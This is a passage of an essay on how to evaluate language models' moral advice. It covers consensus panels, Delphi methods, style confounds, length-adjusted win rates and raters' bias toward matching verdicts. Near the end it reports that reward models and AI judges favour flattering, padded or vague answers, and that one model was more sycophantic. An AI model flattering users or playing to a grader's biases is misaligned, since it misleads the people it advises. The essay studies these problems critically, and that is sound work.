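Bioethicists have long experience of panels that have to reach a moral conclusion. In 1974, the US Congress created a commission to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Albert Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Stephen Toulmin worked for it. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they recalled that the commissioners usually agreed on particular kinds of case, such as which research on children was acceptable, despite their different professions and religious and philosophical views. The commissioners often appealed to different principles to explain their conclusions.

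Jonsen and Toulmin saw this as support for *casuistry*, the method of comparing a new case with earlier ones that have satisfactory solutions (Beekman 2004, *Description of Ethical Bio-Technology Assessment Tools for Agriculture and Food Production*). But the commission also endorsed three broad principles, respect for persons, beneficence and justice, which it set out in the Belmont Report. Its members could agree on principles that were broad enough for each to interpret in their own way.

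If a panel agreed this way about the husband, its verdict might be more trustworthy in one respect, because a priest, a utilitarian and a divorce lawyer who all favour confession for different reasons are less likely to be making the same mistake. But the husband couldn't tell from the verdict which reasons apply to him. A small change in the facts might also end the agreement. If the trust paid $250 a month instead of $25,000, the utilitarian might stop caring while the priest still objected to the lie.

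Jonathan Moreno asked what moral authority this sort of agreement has, first in "Ethics by Committee" (1988) and then in *Deciding Together* (1995). He pointed out that people who agree at one level, such as what to do for a patient, may disagree at another, such as why. He also treated ethics committees as small groups, with the loyalties and pressures that social psychologists have found in other small groups. On this view, a committee's agreement isn't enough to justify its conclusion, and we also need to know how the members came to agree.

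*The use of vignettes within a Delphi exercise* (2010) takes a similar position. It states, "We do not resolve moral questions by plebiscite", but recommends Delphi panels for developing a shared understanding of good practice. The panellists would consider short descriptions of realistic situations, because general principles conflict in practice and simple surveys may miss how professionals weigh them.

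Kate Millar and colleagues went further and dropped consensus as a goal. *Developing the ethical delphi* (2007) introduced their version, a tool for policy-makers deciding on new biotechnologies. Experts exchange opinions anonymously over several rounds, and the organisers map where their values converge and diverge. Researchers have used it to examine the farming of genetically modified fish, according to *A Proposal for a UK Ethics Council for Animal Policy*.

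For the husband, such a map could be more useful than a score. It might show him that every panellist thought he should confess, that most thought lying about the job was worse than lying about the money, and that they were divided over whether he should warn his family first. One weakness of the *Ethical Delphi* is that it was designed for experts. Anonymity helps them speak freely but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whose values the map represents. Experts on fish or on ethics also have no special claim to decide what the public should value.

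### Scoring the reasoning separately from the verdict

Panellists who can't agree on what the husband should do may still agree on whether an answer handles his problem well. Bioethicists have agreed on standards of this kind before. *Standards of practice in empirical bioethics research* reports a project, begun in 2015, in which 16 academics from five European countries used a modified Delphi to agree on 15 standards for research that combines ethics with empirical data.

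*Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, by Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, applies this idea to advice. It sets out how to rate the records that hospital ethics consultants write of their cases. Raters look at how the consultant framed the ethical question, what information they gathered, how good the analysis is, and whether there are suitable conclusions or recommendations. They then give the whole record a single score from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong).

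Raters have found it hard to agree on the quality of clinical ethics consultations. Magnus, in *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, reports reliability between raters of 43% on a four-point scale and 74% for a simple pass or fail. Pass or fail is easier to agree on by luck. Raters who scored at random, using each of the four scores equally often, would match 25% of the time on the full scale and 50% on pass or fail. If Magnus's figures are plain rates of agreement, raters covered about 24% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement on the full scale, and 48% on pass or fail. Pass or fail is still more reliable after this correction, but its reliability is less impressive than the 74% suggests.

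Training raters helps a little. Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018), in *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*, gave 28 ethics consultants a six-session online course in which they rated and discussed real consultation records. The consultants' scores moved closer to those experts had already assigned, and they were best at recognizing very good and very bad records. But only a minority met the target of matching the experts at least 80% of the time. The course treated the experts' scores as correct, so it could make raters more consistent without showing that the experts were right.

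The written record also leaves things out. In *Quality Assessment of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Nadolny, Nowak and colleagues (2021) tried the tool on 21 records, taking an average of 11 minutes for each. They found that the scores depended strongly on the format, because some institutions write a short summary and others a detailed account. They also objected that the tool doesn't cover communication, which may be the core of a consultation. This objection is weaker for a single chatbot reply, since the text is all the husband receives. It would matter more if he had talked with the chatbot for an hour and raters saw only its closing advice.

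A rater using a tool like this could mark GPT-4's reply down for leaving out the invented job and still agree that the husband should confess. A panel should therefore give separate scores for the reasoning and the verdict. If the nine panellists agreed closely on the reasoning but split on the verdict, the researchers would know that the disagreement was about values, which they could only guess from a single score.

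### Panels and language models so far

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, published in October 2025, seems to be the closest anyone has come to using a consensus panel to evaluate language models' moral answers. It compared three models' answers with a physician panel's consensus on 44 cases involving issues such as informed consent, confidentiality and patients who refuse treatment. The researchers then tried to bring the models' answers closer to the panel's.

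| Model | Agreement with the physicians' consensus, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.00 | 0.73 |

These figures are corrected for chance, so Gemini at first agreed with the physicians no more than a random guesser would. Yet agreement was 0.77 among the physicians and 0.73 among the models, so each group on its own would have looked like a panel close to consensus, even though the two groups favored different answers.

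After the adjustment, the models agreed with the panel about as well as the panel's members agreed with each other, which is roughly the best result one could hope for. Like the results from MedEthEx, the program that copied one ethicist's verdicts, this is evidence that models can reproduce their trainers' judgments, but it doesn't show that those judgments were right.

Other recent studies have used panels for related tasks. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* describes a three-round Delphi, with a target of 12 to 15 experts, on the ethical issues raised by a trial of an AI that screens children for diabetic eye disease. The panel did not judge any model's advice. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (October 2026), five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave yes-or-no answers to 60 medical dilemmas. Three researchers reached a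 consensus on how hard each case was and which principles it involved. The study measured how much the models' recommendations varied.

Models have also served as the panel. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* (April 2026) put the 180 questions from a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3. Every model reached consensus on more of the questions than the human experts had, at every randomness setting. This higher rate of consensus is a poor reason to prefer the models, since repeated runs of one model tend to agree whether or not they are right. Replacing nine people with nine runs of GPT-4 would lose most of the dissent that the Delphi method is good at bringing out.

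### Who has a seat

The choice of panellists can determine the result in advance. Fitch and colleagues give the example of a panel on heart disease in which the cardiologists tend to favour angioplasty, a procedure to widen the arteries, and the surgeons tend to oppose it. On moral advice, a similar split might be between people who think spouses owe each other complete honesty and people who don't. The classic rule reports this split as disagreement only if each side has at least three of the nine seats, so it would not report disagreement if the smaller side had two.

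Choosing panellists at random doesn't solve the problem for a panel of nine, just as it didn't for six physicians judging an involuntary hold. Suppose 70% of ethicists would score GPT-4's reply 7 or higher and the other 30% would score it 3 or lower. A random panel would have about a 46% chance of finding the reply appropriate and a 53% chance of finding it uncertain.

A second panel would be a useful check, but we should expect it to differ from the first more on moral advice than on medicine, because there are no trials on questions such as whether to confess a fifteen-year secret. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study in which three panels judged when women should have a hysterectomy and three judged treatments for blocked heart arteries. The hysterectomy panels agreed with one another less, and they had less good evidence from trials to rely on.

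The more basic problem is that the husband is not on the panel. The medical method even discourages panellists from considering individual cases like his. If a panellist says that things are different at her own hospital, the moderator reminds her to rate for an average patient who sees an average physician in an average hospital. That is reasonable for a guideline on heart surgery, but there is no average version of this marriage, and the husband needs to know whether the advice suits his particular situation.

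Splitting cases offers a partial solution. The panel could rate the reply for several versions of the husband, such as one whose spouse already suspects something and one whose spouse has no idea, or one who cares most about ending the deception and one who couldn't bear to lose his family. The husband could then say which version fits him. Six yes-or-no facts would make 64 versions, far below the limit of about 2,000 cases that Fitch and colleagues set for a panel. Rating them all would still be a lot of work for one letter, and impossible for every letter people send to a chatbot.

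A panel could also include people who have been in a similar position. *Methods for ethical assessment*, from the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, says that Norway's committees have lay members because a community with varied values tests arguments better than a uniform one. Someone who had once confessed a secret like the husband's might notice at once that the reply omits the lie about the job. But one such person has almost no effect on a median. If panellist A were that person, changing A's second-round score from 3 to 1 or 7 would leave the median at 7.

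People with relevant experience therefore need at least three of nine seats for their objection to register under the classic rule. Otherwise, the organisers should report their scores separately. A minority report would be better still. If A wrote two sentences about what happened when the lie about the job came out, the husband could decide how far they apply to his own spouse. He could not do that from a summary of the scores, although even A's account would describe a different marriage.

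Good reporting at least lets readers see these choices. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) used a modified Delphi to develop a checklist for reporting consensus studies in medicine, published as *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* says the checklist suits every kind of consensus method and may also be useful in the social sciences. The project's original plan, *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice*, criticizes studies that don't explain how they defined consensus or chose the panel, the two choices that could reverse the verdict on GPT-4's reply.

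A checklist would let readers discount a narrow panel, though it can't make the panel broader. Researchers who try the method on AI advice should also publish every panellist's first-round score and reasons. These are the last opinions the panellists formed independently, and without them nobody could tell that A, B and C had once agreed that the reply was poor.

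## Length, fluency and confidence in ratings of moral advice

If graceful prose sways every panelist, feedback between rounds may not correct for it. Style is also a likely *confound* when researchers compare a model with a human writer. A confound is a feature that affects ratings and varies with what the researchers are testing, so the two effects are mixed.

### How style could raise a score

A long answer looks thorough. In a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students read either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who didn't expect to sit the exam agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who did expect to sit it agreed less after nine weak arguments than after three. Third-party raters, like the students who would escape the exam, have little at stake, so length could impress a panel more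 than it would impress the trust-fund husband.

Fluent text is easy to process, and people sometimes take that ease as a sign that the text is true. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that people were slightly more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easier to read. The fluency of GPT-4's reply might have a similar effect, since a reader who has no trouble with the prose may not stop to ask why it doesn't mention the consulting job.

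People also treat confidence as a sign of competence. When Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people in 2004 to compare two financial advisers, many preferred the one whose forecasts were more extreme, even though that adviser was overconfident. This advantage can disappear when people learn of mistakes. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that mock jurors first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one, but trusted the confident witness less after learning that both had made an error. GPT-4 told the husband as fact that his spouse loves him for who he is. He will probably find out whether that was a mistake, but the people rating the advice never do.

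Moral and positive words can suggest that a writer has good character, and a good impression of one trait encourages good impressions of others. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reviews evidence of this *halo effect*, including a 2018 experiment by Stellar and Willer. Participants judged people who had acted immorally to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should make no difference to job performance.

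Something similar may happen with chatbots. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 758 people moral dilemmas and asked them to imagine consulting a language model. Those who found such models more likeable or more intelligent also thought them more moral, though not more autonomous. The respondents only imagined the advice, so the survey can't show that any feature of a text caused their opinions, and people who like chatbots may simply rate them highly on everything.

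PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment on chatbots' tone. When the stakes were high, people attributed more moral agency to a chatbot that sounded competent, particularly if it recommended a painful trade-off. Zhang, one of the researchers, said a warmer tone may help when the stakes are low. If so, warmth might raise GPT-4's ratings on a letter about concert tickets and lower them on a letter about child abuse.

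### Style in the main comparisons

In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, the students' explanations averaged 324 characters and GPT-4's averaged 405, a quarter more. GPT-4's answers had been much longer before the researchers set a 600-character limit. The researchers did not ask GPT-4 to match the students' length exactly because they wanted to keep its normal manner. They also corrected grammar in both sets and deleted phrases like "In my opinion". Almost all of GPT-4's answers had started with such a phrase, so the deletion made them sound more certain than the originals.

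After giving their ratings, 70% of the raters named length as a difference between the chatbot's writing and a person's, and 70% named word choice. We can't tell from these later answers what had influenced their ratings.

The pair of texts about the gunman shows how hard it is to isolate style. The student wrote that the gunman had hurt an innocent man and robbed "a hard-working person" to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's vocabulary is more impressive, but "right" also names a reason that the student only implied. The student also added the detail about hard work, which isn't in the description. A rater who preferred GPT-4's text could have been responding to any of these differences. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style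 and content may be hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a text means.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a comment in the journal that had published the experiment, makes a firmer claim in its title. The claim may well be right, but ten pairs of texts are not enough to establish it. GPT-4 wrote one text in every pair and an undergraduate wrote the other, so the effect of style can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them. To show that language drove the preference, someone would have to change the language, keep the reasons the same, and see whether the preference changed.

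Dillion and colleagues analysed the wording of the advice in their comparison of GPT-4o with Appiah. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language, which could explain some of its lead but not all of it. Even the part that wording explains might not be superficial. In GPT-4's reply to the husband, the best argument is the sentence about denying his spouse an informed choice, which uses moral language. So does the sentence applauding his honesty, which gives him nothing he can use, and a word count doesn't distinguish between them.

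Terwiesch and Meincke got GPT-4 to copy Appiah's format by giving it one of his published replies as a model and repeatedly revising their instructions. Appiah's replies averaged 343 words and GPT-4's averaged 323. Almost all the experts said they found it hard to guess which replies came from an AI.

The replies were still only partly matched. The researchers adjusted the format but did not assess the quality of the prose. GPT-4's reply to the husband begins by describing "an ethical quandary, one that swirls around issues", whereas Appiah's sample reply begins with what Jewish law holds about inheritance. The average lengths were also closer than the lengths within individual pairs. The standard deviation was 103 words for Appiah's replies and 54 for GPT-4's. If the two lengths were unrelated, the replies in a pair would have differed by about 90 words on average.

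With length and layout roughly matched, the usefulness scores tied. The tie doesn't show that style explains the leads models had in other experiments, because those experiments also used different letters, models and questions. Howe and colleagues held ChatGPT to the columnists' length in their second survey, and it still scored higher. Imitating Appiah may also have lowered GPT-4's scores, if readers would have liked its usual manner better. Having the same model answer the same letters with and without the sample reply would test this. Meincke and colleagues concede that their raters judged the substance of the advice together with its smooth delivery, and they leave separating the two to later research.

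### Typos, pronouns and beliefs about the author

Garcia and colleagues measured several features of style. They told raters that some answers came from an AI and paid them five cents for each answer whose source they identified correctly. Raters took short answers, typos and the first person as signs of a human author. Length and typos did not predict whether raters agreed with an answer, and the first person predicted agreement only in one set of texts that the researchers had altered. In their abstract, Garcia and colleagues make the broader claim that linguistic cues influenced both detection and agreement.

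The same raters agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, so if length makes an answer look like an AI's, longer answers should get less agreement. The effect may have been too small to detect. If a long answer were 20 percentage points more likely to be taken for an AI's, and that belief lowered agreement by 10 points, length would lower agreement by only 2 points. Length might also have raised agreement in another way, such as by making answers seem thorough, and so offset the loss. Or the raters may have first disagreed with an answer and then concluded that an AI had written it.

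Raters tended to disagree with answers containing "lives", "save" or "deaths" and to agree with answers containing "murder". This is weak evidence that style affected the ratings, because people who write about saving lives in these dilemmas usually defend sacrificing someone, and raters may have objected to the sacrifice. Raters also treated talk of costs and benefits as a sign of AI authorship, although the models' answers were no more likely than humans' to endorse sacrificing one person for several.

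The researchers then disguised the older model's answers by having a language model cut each one to under 120 characters, add an occasional spelling mistake, and imitate three examples by real people. Another 77 raters read the disguised answers. In dilemmas like the footbridge case, they identified the author correctly less than 60% of the time, and they agreed with the AI's answers about as often as with the humans'. Raters had agreed more with the AI's answers than with the humans' in those cases when the answers were in their original form, so Garcia and colleagues suggest that the quality of the language had probably contributed to that preference.

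The evidence for that is weaker than it appears. The older model's advantage was not statistically significant even before its answers were disguised. The newer model had a clear advantage, but the researchers never disguised its answers. Cutting an answer to 120 characters also removes reasons as well as polish.

### Rewriting the advice

Another approach is to improve the human's writing rather than make the AI's worse. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. People who give advice at work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, compared the most popular replies with replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. The raters ranked both models' advice above the top-voted human reply.

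In a second study, a language model looked for gaps in each reply and revised it, which made the human replies competitive with the AI's. Revised human replies did best in overall rankings, and revised GPT-4o replies did best on long-term benefit. Because the model filled gaps as well as changing the phrasing, raters may have liked the added content more than the new phrasing.

Two other results suggest that the manner of the replies affected their ratings. GPT-4o beat GPT-5, the newer and generally more capable model, on every measure except sycophancy. When human experts guided the revisions, the replies became less sycophantic and seemed more human, but raters did not consistently prefer them. The forum's users wanted help with problems such as procrastination, so the results may not apply to moral problems, where raters could be warier of a pleasing tone.

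Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a more precise method that changes one feature at a time. A language model asked to lengthen a text will also tidy its grammar and smooth its tone, so they had the model rewrite each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, cancels out most of the accidental changes because the model has rewritten both. With GPT-4's reply to the husband, a researcher could have a model add warmth, then remove it from the result, and ask raters to compare the two rewrites.

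Bharadwaj and colleagues had people choose between two versions of the same answer that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The questions were mostly factual, with some asking for opinions. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), which counts against the idea that padding alone impresses readers. But padding is easy to see when the two versions are side by side. Someone comparing Appiah's advice with GPT-4's is reading two different arguments, and may not notice which sentences are unnecessary.

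The same method could put Appiah's and GPT-4's replies into one neutral style, but some arguments would be lost. In the sample reply, Appiah writes about parents who plan to disinherit any child who marries outside the faith. Part of the case against them is the irony that they would break with Jewish tradition to punish a break with it. A flat paraphrase might leave this point out. To check for such omissions, researchers should ask a few readers to list the reasons in each version before anyone rates them.

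### Adjusting a win rate for length

Researchers can also leave the texts alone and correct the results. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each adviser a quality score q and converts the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, so A leads by 0.41. To allow for style, researchers add a term for each difference in style between the two answers. With length alone, the formula becomes

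chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + β × d))

where d is how much longer A's answer is, in hundreds of words, and β is the value of a hundred extra words.

In an invented example, a model beats a columnist in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. The two answers are equally long in half of the comparisons, and the model's is 160 words longer in the other half.

| Length of the model's answer | Comparisons | Model's win rate | Lead on the Bradley–Terry scale |
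|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the columnist's | 500 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 160 words longer | 500 | 66% | 0.66 |

The extra 160 words are worth 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.50, so β is about 0.31. At equal length the model leads by only 0.16, a 54% win rate. This adjusted rate is also less certain than the original 60%. If the choices are independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 58%, compared with 57% to 63% for the original, so the model may have no real lead.

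A correction for length works only if the difference in length varies from letter to letter. If the model's answers were always 160 words longer, the effect of length on ratings could not be separated from the effect of quality. The uneven lengths in the Wharton experiment would therefore be useful. Other features need their own terms in the correction, and warmth needs two if it raises ratings on minor problems and lowers them on serious ones. However, twenty letters are too few to estimate many terms.

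Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous chatbots, has published rankings adjusted for answers' length and formatting since 2024. Length had a much bigger effect on the votes than headings, bold type or lists did.

### When style is part of the advice

Good advice has to be clear, and often kind. One of the letter-writers in the Wharton experiment had seen a parent abuse a sibling in childhood and wondered whether to reveal it. A well-reasoned but cold reply might be useless to that person, who could stop reading early. Kumar and colleagues counted clarity and respect among the qualities of good advice and had their raters score both.

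Adjusting for style can therefore remove credit for real quality. Suppose a reply to the husband includes 100 words about the invented job, which a rival reply ignores, and wins 58% of comparisons for that reason alone. With β at 0.31, the adjustment would cut its win rate to 50%. The adjustment reflects the general tendency of longer answers to win, and doesn't account for whether these 100 words made the reply better.

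Whether to adjust ratings for length, fluency and confidence depends on the question. The unadjusted win rate is more relevant to someone choosing a chatbot to consult, because they get its style and its reasons together. A claim that a model reasons about ethics as well as Appiah needs a comparison that adjusts for style, but only for features that add nothing to the reasoning.

An experiment could show which features those are. Researchers would write a complete reply to the husband and one that leaves out the invented job, each in a plain version and a polished one, and have different people rate each version. Invented results might look like this:

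| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the invented job | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Leaves it out | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Here polish raises the complete reply by 0.4 points and the incomplete one by 0.9, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.3. Polish has made it harder to tell good advice from bad, so researchers should remove it or adjust for it. If polish had instead helped the complete reply more, perhaps because readers could follow the point about the job, that would be a legitimate benefit of clear writing. If it had raised both equally, raters could still tell the replies apart, and polish would distort only comparisons between a polished adviser and a plain one.

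Researchers could also ask readers to explain afterwards what the reply recommends and why. Clearer prose should improve these explanations, so if it raises ratings without improving them, readers are probably responding to style rather than content. To test how raters respond to confidence, researchers could check whether ratings fall when a reply makes a confident claim without grounds. GPT-4 had good grounds for telling the husband that his secrecy had denied his spouse an informed choice but none for its assurance about love, so raters who can judge confidence properly would mark down only the assurance.

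### Style in automated ratings

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, with the program's scores in place of q. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models give style far more weight than people do. The style features they studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices, compared with −0.12 for people's.

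Reward models probably exaggerate patterns in the choices they learn from. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People do seem to prefer lists, but less strongly than the models' choices suggest. On jargon and vagueness, however, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, usually because they chose the vaguer or more technical answer.

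Language models used as judges had similar faults. They chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An AI judge rating replies to the husband could therefore score GPT-4's applause and reassurance higher than a human panel would. Extra training on pairs in which the padded, vague or flattering answer loses reduced the reward models' rate of disagreement with people, but only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

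## Approving advice because it matches one's own verdict

A rater who ignores style may still like an answer because it matches their own opinion, not because it handles the problem well. Most readers of the trust-fund letter probably have an opinion about whether the husband should tell his spouse before they read GPT-4's advice to confess. Those who already think he should confess will tend to find the advice sensible, and those who think the secret does no harm will tend to find it naive. When researchers ask how useful the advice is, both groups may just be reporting how much they agree with it.

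### How a prior verdict gets into a rating

People tend to judge evidence and arguments by whether they support what they already believe, which psychologists call *biased assimilation*. In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, 1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was more convincing and had better methods. The methods can't explain this, because the researchers swapped them between the two findings for half of the participants.

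Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, thought of more objections to them, and so judged them weaker. If raters of moral advice do the same, someone who thinks the husband should keep quiet will look for faults in GPT-4's reply, and may notice that it never mentions the invented job. Someone who wants him to confess may agree with the reply, read it less carefully, and rate it higher because they missed the omission.

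*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) later found the same bias in ratings of arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found it in ratings of essays on two controversial issues. The 1979 paper's other claim, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, has held up less well. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent, and Guess and Coppock (2020), who also repeated the original experiment, found no sign that unwelcome information strengthens the views it contradicts. That dispute matters little here, since ratings can be biased even when opinions don't change.

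Raters respond to an argument's quality as well as to whether they agree with it. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which left-leaning and right-leaning people each gave higher ratings to their own side's version of an argument that made little sense, although the two versions were almost identical. But the same participants usually preferred arguments with better evidence.

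Ditto, Liu and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (2018). The average correlation between how well information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, and liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. People whom the information suited therefore rated it about half a standard deviation higher than people whom it didn't. If a matching verdict has as large an effect as matching politics, it would add about three-quarters of a point to a usefulness score in the Wharton experiment. Matching alone would then account for GPT-4's 0.11-point lead over Appiah if its verdicts agreed with raters' 15 percentage points more often than his did, but nobody recorded how often either of them agreed with the raters.

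### Agreement and perceived expertise

Agreement also affects what people think of the adviser. In 2011 Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans the impressive credentials of fictional scientists and what each had written about a disputed risk such as climate change. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist an expert if the scientist took the position most common among people who shared their cultural values.

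In that experiment, the opinion and the expertise concerned the same subject. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) separated them in *Epistemic spillovers*. Participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and also answered political questions. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four sources, which were presented as other people but were actually computer programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. Within each pair, one was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%. Participants then rated each source's skill with shapes and chose whom to consult on further shapes, believing that good performance would earn them a bonus.

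| Source | Rated skill with shapes (0–100) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's politics, 80% accurate | 75 | 33% |
| Shares the participant's politics, 50% accurate | 69 | 30% |
| Opposed politics, 80% accurate | 63 | 24% |
| Opposed politics, 50% accurate | 56 | 13% |

Shared politics raised a source's rated skill by 12 or 13 points, while actual accuracy raised it by only 6 or 7. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative effect of politics, because participants saw each source classify just 20 shapes, and Marks and colleagues continued only with the 97 of 154 people who had correctly learned which sources shared their views. Still, if agreeing about voting ages can make someone seem better at sorting shapes, agreeing about the husband's marriage could easily make an adviser seem wiser.

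Raters may be especially likely to approve advice because it matches their own verdict when the question is a moral one. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a survey experiment with US adults, found that biased assimilation of expert advice was strongest for attitudes that people held with moral conviction. Raters probably feel such conviction more often about moral questions, such as infidelity, than about practical ones, such as beach gear.

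People who know that an adviser is a machine may not approve of its advice even when it matches their own verdict. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, reports that participants often refused to give a robot adviser credit for advice that fitted their own thinking. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A match should therefore influence approval most in blind ratings, where AI advice has done best.

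### How a split verdict can produce a 60% preference

Suppose that 70% of raters think the husband should confess and 30% think he should keep quiet. They compare two equally well-reasoned answers, one for each verdict, and each rater picks the answer that matches their own verdict 80% of the time. The share of choices that goes to the answer recommending confession is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

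So it wins 62% of the choices with no advantage in reasoning. Lay raters in the first Wharton experiment chose GPT-4's reply 59.6% of the time, a similar share. Raters' preference for advice that matches their own verdict could therefore explain the Wharton result, but the example is no evidence that it does.

There is also reason to doubt that matching explains the whole 59.6%. Raters in that experiment read about twenty different problems, and matching helps an adviser overall only if that adviser takes the popular side more often. If GPT-4 and Appiah took it equally often, GPT-4's 62% win rate on letters where it took the popular side would be offset by its 38% on letters where Appiah did. On letters where they gave the same verdict, matching would favour neither. For matching alone to produce 59.6%, they would have had to disagree about every letter, with GPT-4 on the popular side nine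 times out of ten. Matching could more easily explain the 53.7% in the larger blind experiment, where it would be enough for them to disagree about half the letters and for GPT-4 to take the popular side in four-fifths of those.

The value of a popular verdict depends on how evenly people are split. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone with two children had declined to pay for a brother's graduate school. Each dilemma has verdicts from about 32 commenters on average. The last column of the table applies the 80% matching rate to the middle of each band.

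| Share of commenters on the majority side | Dilemmas | Choices won by the majority-verdict answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 324 | 53% |
| 60–70% | 324 | 59% |
| 70–80% | 324 | 65% |
| 80–90% | 323 | 71% |
| 90–100% | 323 | 77% |

The bands are almost exactly equal in size, so we can't infer from them how often people on the forum disagree this much. But researchers can find plenty of real dilemmas at every level of disagreement, and a study's result could depend heavily on which ones it uses. If one adviser takes the popular side and the other takes the unpopular side, the first gains little from a set of close calls but a great deal from a set of lopsided ones.

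Language models seem inclined towards popular opinions. Russo and colleagues found that models' verdicts were close to commenters' when commenters largely agreed, but on divisive dilemmas the models often kept giving the same verdict. The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The ten values that models mentioned most, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. A model could therefore match a typical rater's reasons as well as the verdict.

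An adviser could also try to please everyone by giving several points of view. Russo and colleagues had 100 people compare ordinary AI explanations with ones that combined several perspectives. Participants rated the combined versions 0.35 points higher out of 7 for reflecting multiple views, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The paper reports this preference as significant, although with about 500 comparisons the margin of error on a simple percentage is over four points.

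### Agreement as part of a quality score

In the experiment comparing GPT-4 with undergraduates, Aharoni and colleagues averaged ten qualities, including agreement, into a single score. GPT-4's lead on agreement, 2.10 out of a possible 10, was among its largest.

The researchers justified the averaging with *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. It came to 0.824, above the 0.80 they had set in advance. For ten questions with similar spreads, the formula is roughly

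alpha = 10r / (1 + 9r)

where r is the average correlation between two questions. An alpha of 0.824 implies that r is about 0.32.

Raters may have scored GPT-4 higher for intelligence, trustworthiness and everything else because they recognized real merit in its explanations, or because they agreed with it and let that agreement influence their other answers, which would be a halo effect. The ten questions would be correlated in the same way in both cases. Alpha is calculated from those correlations, so it can't show which one occurred.

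Alpha also depends on differences between raters, and every rater here read the same ten pairs of texts, so the quality of the texts did not vary between raters. Raters who favoured GPT-4 on one question tended to favour it on others, perhaps because they were better at seeing its merits or because they shared its opinions.

Leaving out agreement would lower the mean lead only slightly, from 1.29 across all ten qualities to 1.20 across the other nine. But if agreeing with GPT-4 made people think it more virtuous and trustworthy, their agreement would still affect those nine scores.

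Agreement with its verdicts probably wasn't the main reason for GPT-4's lead in this experiment, though. Its median lead was 0.90 out of 5 for the five harmful acts and 0.40 for the five breaches of convention. Both texts about the gunman condemned the robbery, so raters couldn't have preferred one for its verdict. People disagree more about wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, so if verdicts had been behind GPT-4's lead, it would probably have been larger for the conventions. Raters who said they agreed more with GPT-4 may have meant that they liked its reasons or its wording.

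### Telling a match from good reasoning

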